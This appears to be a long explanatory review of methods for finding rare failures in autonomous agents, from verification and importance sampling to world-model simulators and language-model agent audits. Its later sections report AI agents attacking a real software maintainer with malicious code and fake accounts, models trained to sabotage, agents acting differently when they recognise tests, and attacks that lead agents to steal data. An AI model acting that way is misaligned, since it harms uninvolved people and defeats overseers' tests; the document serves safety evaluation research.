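Their remedy assumes what they call orthogonal monotonicity: if the agent fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects. Each pass then proves that all milder scenarios are safe. If the parking agent succeeds on a ramp with a 6-degree slope and 2 millimetres of ice, it will succeed on any ramp that is no steeper and no icier. The method treats as failures all the scenarios that no pass has proved safe, plus any that a neural network adds to simplify the region's shape. It then estimates the probability of that enlarged region. This probability can't be smaller than the true risk, so a poor network makes the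 bound looser but doesn't invalidate it.

The researchers applied the method to a simulated car following another that speeds up and slows down at random. They calculated that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million. Random testing would take 3.7 months. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) builds on the same framework.

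The assumption makes sense for physical limits such as braking distance, but learned agents can easily violate it. The parking agent that crashes when both neighbouring bays are empty fails in an easier scenario than those it passes, and Ruderman and colleagues' navigators stayed lost even after walls were removed from their mazes. For such agents, the calculated bound could be too low. The method also assumes that the random inputs follow a bell curve, though the researchers expect it to extend to mixtures of bell curves and some similar distributions.

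### Proving that an agent cannot fail

Kohli and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can formally guarantee an agent's behaviour. A proof can, because it covers every scenario in a stated set, including any hidden group within it. Most proofs about neural networks start by calculating limits on the network's output.

Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers, the distance to a pedestrian, a, between 1 and 2 metres, and the car's speed, b, between 0 and 1 metre per second. It has two hidden units and one output:

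- h₁ = a + b, or 0 if that is negative
- h₂ = a − b, or 0 if that is negative
- braking = h₁ − h₂, where a negative number means acceleration

The engineers want to prove that the output never falls below −0.3. To compute interval bounds, they pass the ranges through the network one layer at a time. The first hidden unit, h₁, lies between 1 and 3 and the second, h₂, between 0 and 2, so the output lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the lower bound of −1 is below −0.3. That bound is lower than it needs to be because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs only at a distance of 1 metre, with the largest h₂, which occurs only at 2 metres.

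A verifier can tighten the limit by splitting the problem. If it treats distances from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2 separately, the lower limit rises to −0.5 in both cases. With four equal ranges it rises to −0.25, which proves the requirement. The verifier can also keep formulas instead of plain ranges. Here a + b and a − b are never negative, so the output is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which lies between 0 and 2. In larger networks, some units switch between zero and a positive value within the range, so the verifier has to use approximate formulas and usually split the problem as well.

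Verification methods based on bounds are sound, so a completed proof is valid. Without enough splitting, though, they are incomplete, and a failed proof attempt doesn't mean that the network is unsafe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), reports that these methods consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of properties to check grows. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the main tools, also emphasises how well the tool scales.

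### What verifiers have proved about controllers

The most mature verification tools check one decision at a time. For example, they can prove that a policy never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, as long as sensor noise stays within set limits. But small errors can add up over many decisions, each reasonable on its own, and end in a collision. To rule that out, a verifier has to calculate every state the system could reach at each step, using both the network and the equations of motion. The calculated set also includes some states the system can't reach, and these lead to more such states at the next step.

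In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural controllers. In eight of them, the controller meets its requirement. The table lists how long each proof took.

| Controller | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| TORA 1, a mechanical oscillator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
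| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

This is progress, since an older verifier needed four and a half hours for the unicycle. But the largest systems any of the tools certified have only six state variables.

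Several obstacles prevent proofs about large policies in rich environments. Verifying a network of this type is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the network's size. Most methods also assume that the equations governing the environment are known, at least approximately. The parking agent sees through a camera, and nobody has a formula for every image a pedestrian could produce. Marzari and colleagues add that policies with memory are harder still, because verification requires working out which memories the agent could actually have. Transformers are also difficult to verify because their attention mechanism doesn't fit the piecewise-linear calculations many verifiers rely on.

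Some researchers relax the guarantee to save time. On one aircraft-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe decisions. A probabilistic method mapped about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Others make the controller easier to verify from the start. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train the controller and its mathematical certificate together.

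Even a proof covers only the scenarios it specifies, so the verified controller that Sinha and colleagues tested could still miss its target.

### Test miles or chosen scenarios?

When a proof isn't feasible, testers have to decide how to divide their tests. Car companies often prefer testing chosen, high-risk scenarios to accumulating miles of driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that neither approach is always better.

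One model measures how much risk remains after testing and repair. Suppose an agent has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario. If t random tests miss the fault, the risk stays at q. If they find it, engineers repair it and the risk falls to zero. The expected remaining risk is therefore q(1 − q)^t. When the tester chooses scenarios instead of drawing them at random, the tester divides driving into n categories and runs t/n tests in each.

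Take 10,000 tests, ten categories and a fault with q = 0.0001 that lies entirely in one category.

| | Fault in a rare category | Fault in a common category |
|---|---|---|
| Category's share of driving | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance of failure within it | 10% | 0.02% |
| Chance that 10,000 random tests miss the fault | 37% | 37% |
| Chance that 1,000 tests per category miss it | almost zero | 82% |

Chosen scenarios work better than random driving when the faulty category makes up much less than 1/n of driving, because that category then gets more tests. When it makes up much more than 1/n, too many of the chosen tests go to other categories. The model assumes that each repair removes the whole fault and creates no new ones. KataGo's repeated repairs show that this assumption is optimistic.

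The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that often causes failures. A tester who covers every category still can't tell how much risk remains without knowing how often each category occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues conclude that testers should decide when to stop based on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

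In the example with the hidden group, a test chosen with the failure predictor is about 50 times as likely as a random test to be a hard scenario, but only half as likely to be a hidden one. A tester who can't tell which kind of fault the agent has should keep a substantial share of the budget for random tests.

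## Do failures found in simulated or generated worlds happen in the real one?

Almost all the failures described so far happened in simulators. For a Go program this makes no difference, because it plays the same game in testing and in use. A parking agent's simulator, however, only approximates real tyres, cameras and pedestrians, and a search can exploit errors in those approximations as readily as errors in the agent. If the simulated tyres wrongly lose all grip at one steering angle on wet ground, an optimiser that minimises the agent's score will move towards scenarios that use this angle, and will report crashes that no real car would have.

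As the agent improves, false crashes make up a larger share of the crashes found in simulation. Suppose the simulator produces a false crash in 1 scenario in 100,000. If the agent really crashes once in 1,000 scenarios, about 1% of the simulated crashes are false, but if it really crashes once in 10 million, about 99% are false.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call such results false alarms. They call the opposite error false confidence, when a simulator is easier than reality and hides a real failure. They reviewed 235 studies, of which 76% tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 studies measured more than one kind of difference, such as both sensor images and safety outcomes. More realistic images don't guarantee that a car will get the same pass or fail result in simulated and physical tests.

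A wrong scenario distribution makes risk figures wrong even in a perfect simulator. In the earlier example with icy ramps, the estimated crash risk was 0.00005. If drivers meet icy ramps ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true risk is about 0.0005. The estimate is unbiased only for the distribution the tester assumed, so running more tests won't correct it. But the tester can put the corrected p(x) into the weights and recalculate the risk from the same runs, if those runs include enough of the scenarios that turn out to be common.

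Zhao and colleagues argue that testers still lack a rigorous way to determine how a simulator's fidelity affects risk. They propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity for how well synthetic and real test results agree.

### Background cars that learn when to be dangerous

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others introduced dense reinforcement learning in *Nature* in 2023. It combines an unbiased estimate of the crash rate with tests of a real car. The agent under test drives through simulated traffic. The cars around it normally behave like human drivers, but a neural network decides when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

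Training this network with ordinary reinforcement learning is difficult because traffic is rarely dangerous. Suppose a two-minute drive has 1,200 decision steps and ends in a crash that depended on ten of them. The algorithm has to identify those ten, and most drives contain no crash to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps without danger from the training data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, it keeps moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

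*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that stores its estimates in a table instead of a network.

1. Simple driver models stand in for the agent. The developers use them to identify critical states, in which a crash is possible.
2. Each training run starts in a critical state, and the background cars try out manoeuvres.
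3. The program removes the uncritical states from the run and joins up the critical ones.
4. A crash earns a reward of 1, which the program passes back along the shortened run. Each manoeuvre in each critical state gets an estimated crash probability, Q.

During testing, a background car in a critical state picks a manoeuvre with

chosen probability = (natural probability × Q) / (sum of natural probability × Q over all manoeuvres)

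Suppose a human driver beside the agent would cut in with probability 0.001, and cutting in leads to a crash 1% of the time. Staying in lane leads to a crash once in a million times. Multiplying each action's probability by its crash rate gives 0.00001 for cutting in and about 0.000001 for staying in lane. The background car chooses between the actions in proportion to these products, so it cuts in about 91% of the time. Each time it does, the tester multiplies the run's weight by 0.001/0.91, or about 0.0011.

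In uncritical states the background cars drive naturally, so the weight stays the same. If only three of 200 steps are critical, the weight is the product of only three factors, which makes it less likely to become extreme over a long run. Removing steps from the training data doesn't bias the estimated crash rate, because the test runs still contain every step and the weights correct for what the background cars did.

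The method sped up the evaluation of automated cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, but it depends on identifying the right states as critical. Yang, Bai and colleagues warn that the estimated crash rate may be too low if the agent is unsafe in states where the stand-in is safe, because the background cars will rarely create those crashes. They therefore use several stand-ins and adjust the mix as test results come in.

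### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng, Liu and their co-workers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a highway track and an urban one. The other cars were virtual, so collisions caused no damage. An augmented-reality system linked them to the real car, and they reacted to its movements.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, have since applied the approach to the latest version of Autoware. They first checked the simulated traffic against crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor. This match doesn't show how human drivers would react to an automated car that behaves oddly.

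Autoware then drove about 3,500 simulated laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. It crashed about once every 330 miles, 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The laps also exposed faults in the program. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car also stopped for vehicles facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, which is independent evidence that the failure was real.

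On the test track, a real Lincoln running the same program crashed into virtual cars in various ways, consistent with the simulation. In one crash, the Lincoln had a green light and slowed down, but still hit a virtual car running a red. These tests are good evidence that such failures also occur with real steering and brakes. They provide little evidence about perception, because the researchers gave the program the exact position of every vehicle instead of relying on the car's sensors. The researchers also don't report a crash rate for the track, so the tests can't confirm the simulated rate.

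Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla using its own sensors. It faced a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. The Tesla passed all ten tests, but if the tests had been drawn at random, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

### Video models as testing grounds

Engineers find it hard to simulate everything a camera might see. A video world model learns from recordings to generate the images that should follow from the current camera images and the robot's next actions. The real policy then chooses its next actions based on the generated images, and this repeats. In DreamTest, by contrast, the imagined episodes also contain an imitation of the agent.

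*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator, built at Google DeepMind from Veo 2, a text-to-video model. The researchers trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings and had it generate the views from the robot's four cameras together to keep them consistent. To create a new scene, they describe a change in words, such as replacing a banana with a pink brush. An image-editing model alters the overhead photograph, and another version of Veo fills in the other three views. The policy then acts in the generated scene for eight seconds, and people judge whether it succeeded.

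The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which controls a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, although the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. The researchers built real copies of the edited scenes with coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect the best version least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up most. It ranked the versions less accurately on new objects, where all of them did badly.

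The researchers also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The real robot behaved the same way when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. They don't report what share of the generated failures recurred on the real robot, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Generated physics was least reliable when the robot touched objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

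Waymo (2026) based its driving simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or describe new weather in words. The model generates camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings, and it can produce a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo's announcement doesn't compare the generated scenes with real trials. There may be hardly any real trials with an elephant, so the physics is hardest to check in the rare scenes where a generated test would be most useful.

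### How closely predictions match real trials

Papers on newer world models report close agreement with real results. Three of these models simulate robots and use more than video of ordinary demonstrations. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses recordings of a robot playing on its own, *Physical Canvas* (2026) adds touch, and *ProWorld* (2026) adds feedback about the robot's own position. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents another robot simulator, HF-WM, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) covers driving.

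| World model | What the researchers compared | Size of the correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| Veo-based simulator | One policy under different kinds of change | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with 20 real and 50 generated trials each | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.89 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| HF-WM | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
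| Xiaomi | Six driving policies, on late braking and hazardous lane changes | 0.84 and 0.88 |

The correlation of 0.84 is imprecise because it comes from only six driving policies, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. HF-WM received the recorded actions of each policy in each session, so the policies never had to react to generated images. Simulating a new scenario is harder because no recorded actions exist for it.

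Small differences can also matter more for rare failures than for average performance. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a driving model's plans from real camera frames with its plans from simulated versions of the same frames. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99% of frames. But the model replans about every half second in the simulation, so if 1% of decisions also differed there, it would make a different go-or-stop decision about once a minute.

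### Generated worlds that are too forgiving

Predictions can also be biased even when they correlate highly with real results. ProWorld's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with real success rates before its training data included recordings of failures. But by the developers' fitted line, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would have a predicted success rate of about 26%. Adding the failures lowers this to about 19%.

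Other researchers have found the same bias toward success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested tended to make tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline world models turned failed grasps into successful ones. Its training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although this error was measured against a conventional simulator, not a real robot. The Veo-based simulator erred in the other direction, which is safer for testing because a false alarm leads to extra checks, while a missed failure can happen on the road.

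*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven world models reproduce a policy's failures. Its main comparison was also with a conventional simulator, which was run repeatedly to measure how much results vary between runs. The world model that best predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on that measure, but only 0.05 on the stage of the task at which policies failed. Repeated runs of the simulator had a correlation of 0.90 on failure stage. In one block-sorting task, the policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed at placing in 16%. In one of the world models, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on placing when grasping was the main problem.

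Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The world models understated the difference in 95% of comparisons, which is the result that matters most for failure search. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. An optimiser searching in these models would get little guidance towards the failure, and in four of the seven it would move away from it.

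Generated failures may match real ones more closely with better training data, since PlayWorld's predicted mix of failure types broadly matched the real one. *WM-Cov* (2026) recommends checking generated failures before counting them as evidence, because some are duplicates and others involve unrealistic motion or contradict the map.

### Forecasting failures from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a method for forecasting which conditions will make a robot policy fail. It starts from photographs taken at the beginning of ordinary episodes and doesn't require running or generating any episodes in those conditions.

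1. An image-editing model changes each photograph, for example by making the light blue or adding a person. It makes four versions, and a second model keeps the best one, or none if all are poor.
2. The policy's own network turns each edited photograph into a list of numbers. The program measures how far this list is from those of the most similar ordinary photographs.
3. The program flags every photograph whose distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted failure rate is the share of photographs it flags.

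If the policy fails 35% of the time in ordinary conditions, the program sets the threshold so that it flags 35% of ordinary photographs. If it then flags 80 out of 100 photographs with blue light, it predicts an 80% failure rate under that light. RoboART therefore predicts failures without learning from any, by treating unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. Measuring unfamiliarity inside the policy's network helps because a change that the policy ignores should barely affect the score.

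The researchers checked the forecasts with more than 500 trials on a real robot arm, covering two grasping policies and 12 changed conditions. Predicted and measured failure rates differed by 10 percentage points on average for a policy that used a motion planner for part of each movement, and by 19 points for one that didn't. With about 20 trials and 100 photographs per condition, chance would produce an average difference of up to about 10 points. So the forecasts for the policy with the planner were about as accurate as the experiment could measure, but the errors for the other policy were larger than chance would explain.

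Changing the table's height by a few centimetres raised the failure rate of the policy with the planner from about 35% to 90%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table would matter far more, which would have been hard to guess. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions where RoboART had predicted the worst performance. The policy's success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, so the forecasts had identified weaknesses worth fixing.

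RoboART can't detect changes that don't show in a photograph, such as objects being heavier. It also looks only at the start of an episode, so it may miss problems that develop later. The edited images have flaws too. For example, when the editing model changes the lighting, it leaves the shadows unchanged.

### Confirming failures in the real world

Testers usually check for false alarms by repeating each failure in a more realistic setting. They might move from a fast simulator to a more detailed one, then to the car's real computer with simulated inputs, then to a real car among virtual traffic, and finally to a real car among props on a track. Each step removes some of the simulator's errors, but each run takes more time or money. Liu and colleagues drove thousands of laps in simulation but had time for only ten tests of the Tesla.

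One real run per failure isn't enough. If a failure happens in 30% of real attempts, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, and the tester needs nine runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking 50 such failures could take 450 runs, or about 38 hours at five minutes per run.

Confirmation can't reveal failures that the simulator lacks, because the tester repeats only the scenarios in which the agent failed. If the simulator has no reflections on wet ground, and the parking agent mistakes a reflection for a free bay, no search in that simulator will find the problem. The real risk has two parts:

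real risk = (simulated risk × share of simulated failures that recur in reality) + (share of scenarios passed in simulation × share of those that fail in reality)

Suppose the simulated risk is 1 in 100,000 and 60% of simulated failures recur in reality. Those failures add 0.000006 to the real risk. To measure the risk from failures that the simulator misses, the tester also has to repeat simulated passes in reality, chosen at random from the scenario distribution. If 1,000 are repeated and all pass, the upper limit on their failure rate is 0.3% by the rule of three, which is 500 times the risk from the failures that recur. Lowering that limit to 0.000006 would take about 500,000 real episodes without a failure.

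## Do the methods work for agents built on language models?

Many newer agents take instructions in words and act through software. One example is an office assistant, run by a language model, that reads email, edits files and runs commands. Looking for its rare failures requires the same parts as testing the parking agent, but most of them take a different form.

| | Parking agent | Office assistant |
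|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Bay, light, weather, pedestrian | Request, files, tools, incoming messages |
| Source of scenarios | Simulator settings | A language model that writes the request and files, and often plays the user |
| Failure | Contact with anything | For example, sending a client's records to a stranger |
| Failure detector | The simulator | Usually another language model that reads the record of the run |
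| Severity | Gap in metres | A judge's score, such as 1 to 5 |

Risk estimation needs the probability of each scenario, p(x), but there is no agreed distribution over what people might ask an assistant to do or what attackers might put in its inbox. There is also no miss distance to measure whether a search is getting closer to a failure.

A judge's false alarms, like a simulator's false crashes, matter most when the agent rarely fails. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless runs and the agent fails once in 10,000 runs, the share of runs flagged will be about 300 times the true failure rate. The search can still find failures, because someone can read the flagged records and pick out the real ones.

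### Generated attacks on eleven agents

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) automates such tests for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, install add-ons and keep notes between sessions. Language models write a harmless task with working files, and another model then adds an attack. The agent runs in a fresh, isolated copy of the real software. A judge model reads the whole record of the run and counts a failure only if the agent took the harmful action, because an agent can say it refuses and still take that action.

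About half of the 1,512 attacks use tricks familiar from attacks on chatbots, such as asking the model to play a role. The others exploit abilities that chatbots lack, for instance by spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Ma and colleagues ran each test three times on each of eleven language models.

| Share of tests that triggered the risk | Chatbot-style attacks | Agent-specific attacks |
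|---|---|---|
| In at least one of three runs | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| In at least two | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| In all three | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| Average per run | 15.5% | 34.4% |

The first three rows add up to the average number of triggered runs per test, so a third of that sum is the rate per run. The agent-specific attacks more than doubled the failures by any of these measures. The agents completed most of the tasks without an attack, so broken set-ups don't explain the result.

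The models had different weaknesses. Agent-specific attempts to steal data never succeeded against two of them and always succeeded against another. A predictor trained on one model's failures may not work for another, as with the CoopNavi agents.

A person labelled 200 of the records and disagreed with the judge on seven. Five of these were false alarms among 150 harmless runs, a rate of about 3%. That is higher than the 2.2% of runs in which GPT-5.4, the safest model, gave in to chatbot-style attacks, so some of GPT-5.4's recorded failures may be the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. The human labels check its judgments, but not whether it left out whole kinds of attack.

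These percentages don't measure the risk in use, which also depends on how often such attacks occur. A trigger rate of 34% would mean about one failure in 29,000 conversations if 1 in 10,000 contained such an attack, and about one in 29 million if 1 in 10 million did.

### Auditors that adapt during the run

ASEval's model plans each attack before the run begins, whereas an automated auditor adjusts its approach during the run, as the learner in adaptive stress testing does. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an open-source auditing tool in which a person writes a short instruction, called a seed. A language model acts as the auditor. It builds a scenario from the seed, plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. Judge models then score the record of the run. Anthropic ran each agent on 181 seeds with two different auditors, and three judges scored every run.

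Anthropic recommends testing draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is an informal version of Uesato and colleagues' continuation approach, because it uses a related but less reliable model to find where the agent might fail.

Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing agents. Their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary". In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), one of Petri's scores separated ordinary models almost perfectly from copies with their safety behaviour removed, which supports using the scores for comparison.

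Changing the auditor can greatly change the result. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents a specially trained auditor that tests real command-line agents instead of simulating their tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a harm score of 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. Petri scored it at 12.9 even with ANCHOR's tasks and a stronger auditor model. A tester using only Petri would have thought this agent much safer than it was. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving an auditor more material doesn't always help, since supplying a codebase sometimes reduced the behaviour the auditor was trying to bring out.

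One way to test an auditor is to give it agents with known faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five models, and a saboteur that concealed its aims would be harder to catch.

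Anthropic has since connected Petri to Bloom, another of its tools. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*, Petri surveys many behaviours and Bloom examines particular ones in depth.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A developer might test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate which rare behaviors will appear at that larger scale. Their method relies on language models normally choosing their words partly at random. A request that the model refuses every time in testing may therefore still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. This chance, which they call the elicitation probability, is the f(x) of the earlier sections. It gives testers a graded signal instead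 of only a pass or fail.

1. The tester draws a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the distribution expected in use.
2. For each request, the tester finds the elicitation probability p, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. The tester converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. The highest of 1,000 has a rarity of 1 in 1,000, the second highest 1 in 500, and so on.
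5. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

The line is roughly straight because of a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is two thirds in this invented example.

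| Rarity of the request | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

No request in the test was likely to produce a harmful answer, but among 100,000 requests the tester should expect one that produces a harmful answer in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

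Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

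The method did better at forecasting how many requests would have an elicitation probability above a threshold that almost no requests had reached in testing. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 6 to 7 on average, and the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

These forecasts assume that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt. The line also can't predict kinds of failure missing from the sample. For an agent, estimating p usually requires repeating a whole task. At ten minutes a run, repeating 1,000 tasks 100 times each would take almost two years of computer time, though many runs can be done in parallel.

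Importance sampling also works for language models when the input distribution is known exactly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the chance that small models would produce a given rare output. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the output, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both worked better than random sampling.

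### Past conversations as the scenario distribution

A company that already has users can draw test scenarios from how they use its product. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real traffic.

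*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4. In 6 of 9 categories of forbidden content, the forecasts were closer to the real rates than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. They were also more accurate than assuming no change since the previous model in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the rate had changed less, they were more accurate in only 3 of 9 categories, so for a model much like its predecessor, the predecessor's failure rate may be the better forecast.

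Differences between the replay and the real product caused more errors than changes in what users asked. I expect these differences to be a bigger problem for agents, because a developer can replay a chat from its text, but replaying an agent's task also requires the files, websites and accounts as they were at the time. Outside testers usually don't have the conversations to replay.

### When the agent recognises a test

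All these estimates assume that an agent fails in a scenario equally often in testing and in use. A language model may pick up signs that it is in a test and act differently. If r is the share of test runs in which it does so, then

measured failure rate = r × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two models both fail in 10% of runs they take to be real and never fail when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 2% of tests, so its measured failure rate is 9.8%. The newer one recognises 90%, so its measured rate is 1%. The newer model looks about ten times safer but would fail just as often in deployment. Importance weights can't correct this, because they only adjust for how often the tester chose each scenario.

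*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested how well a judge model could tell Petri audits from real coding sessions. The judge saw one of each and was asked which was the test. It mistook the audit for the real session in 4.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases raised this to 32.8%. The agent cheated on its coding tasks about as often as before, so at least in this case the less realistic audits hadn't missed much cheating.

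Realistic materials helped far less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, audits with real materials almost never passed as real, and only 19.3% did when the scenario was also rewritten. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Testers may therefore be unable to make the most dangerous scenarios convincing, and an agent that encounters such a scenario in real use may mistake it for a test.

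### An attack on a real person, replayed

In July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing how well models solve a hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as part of the exercise.

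Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. When a long task outgrows a model's memory, software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary from just before the attack, saying that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut this to 3 runs in 25. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said it would do harm, so questioning an agent can't replace running it on the task.

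Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the incident was a fluke. They recorded how far each run went, from looking into an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. These stages form a rough severity scale, which most tests of language models lack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
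|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
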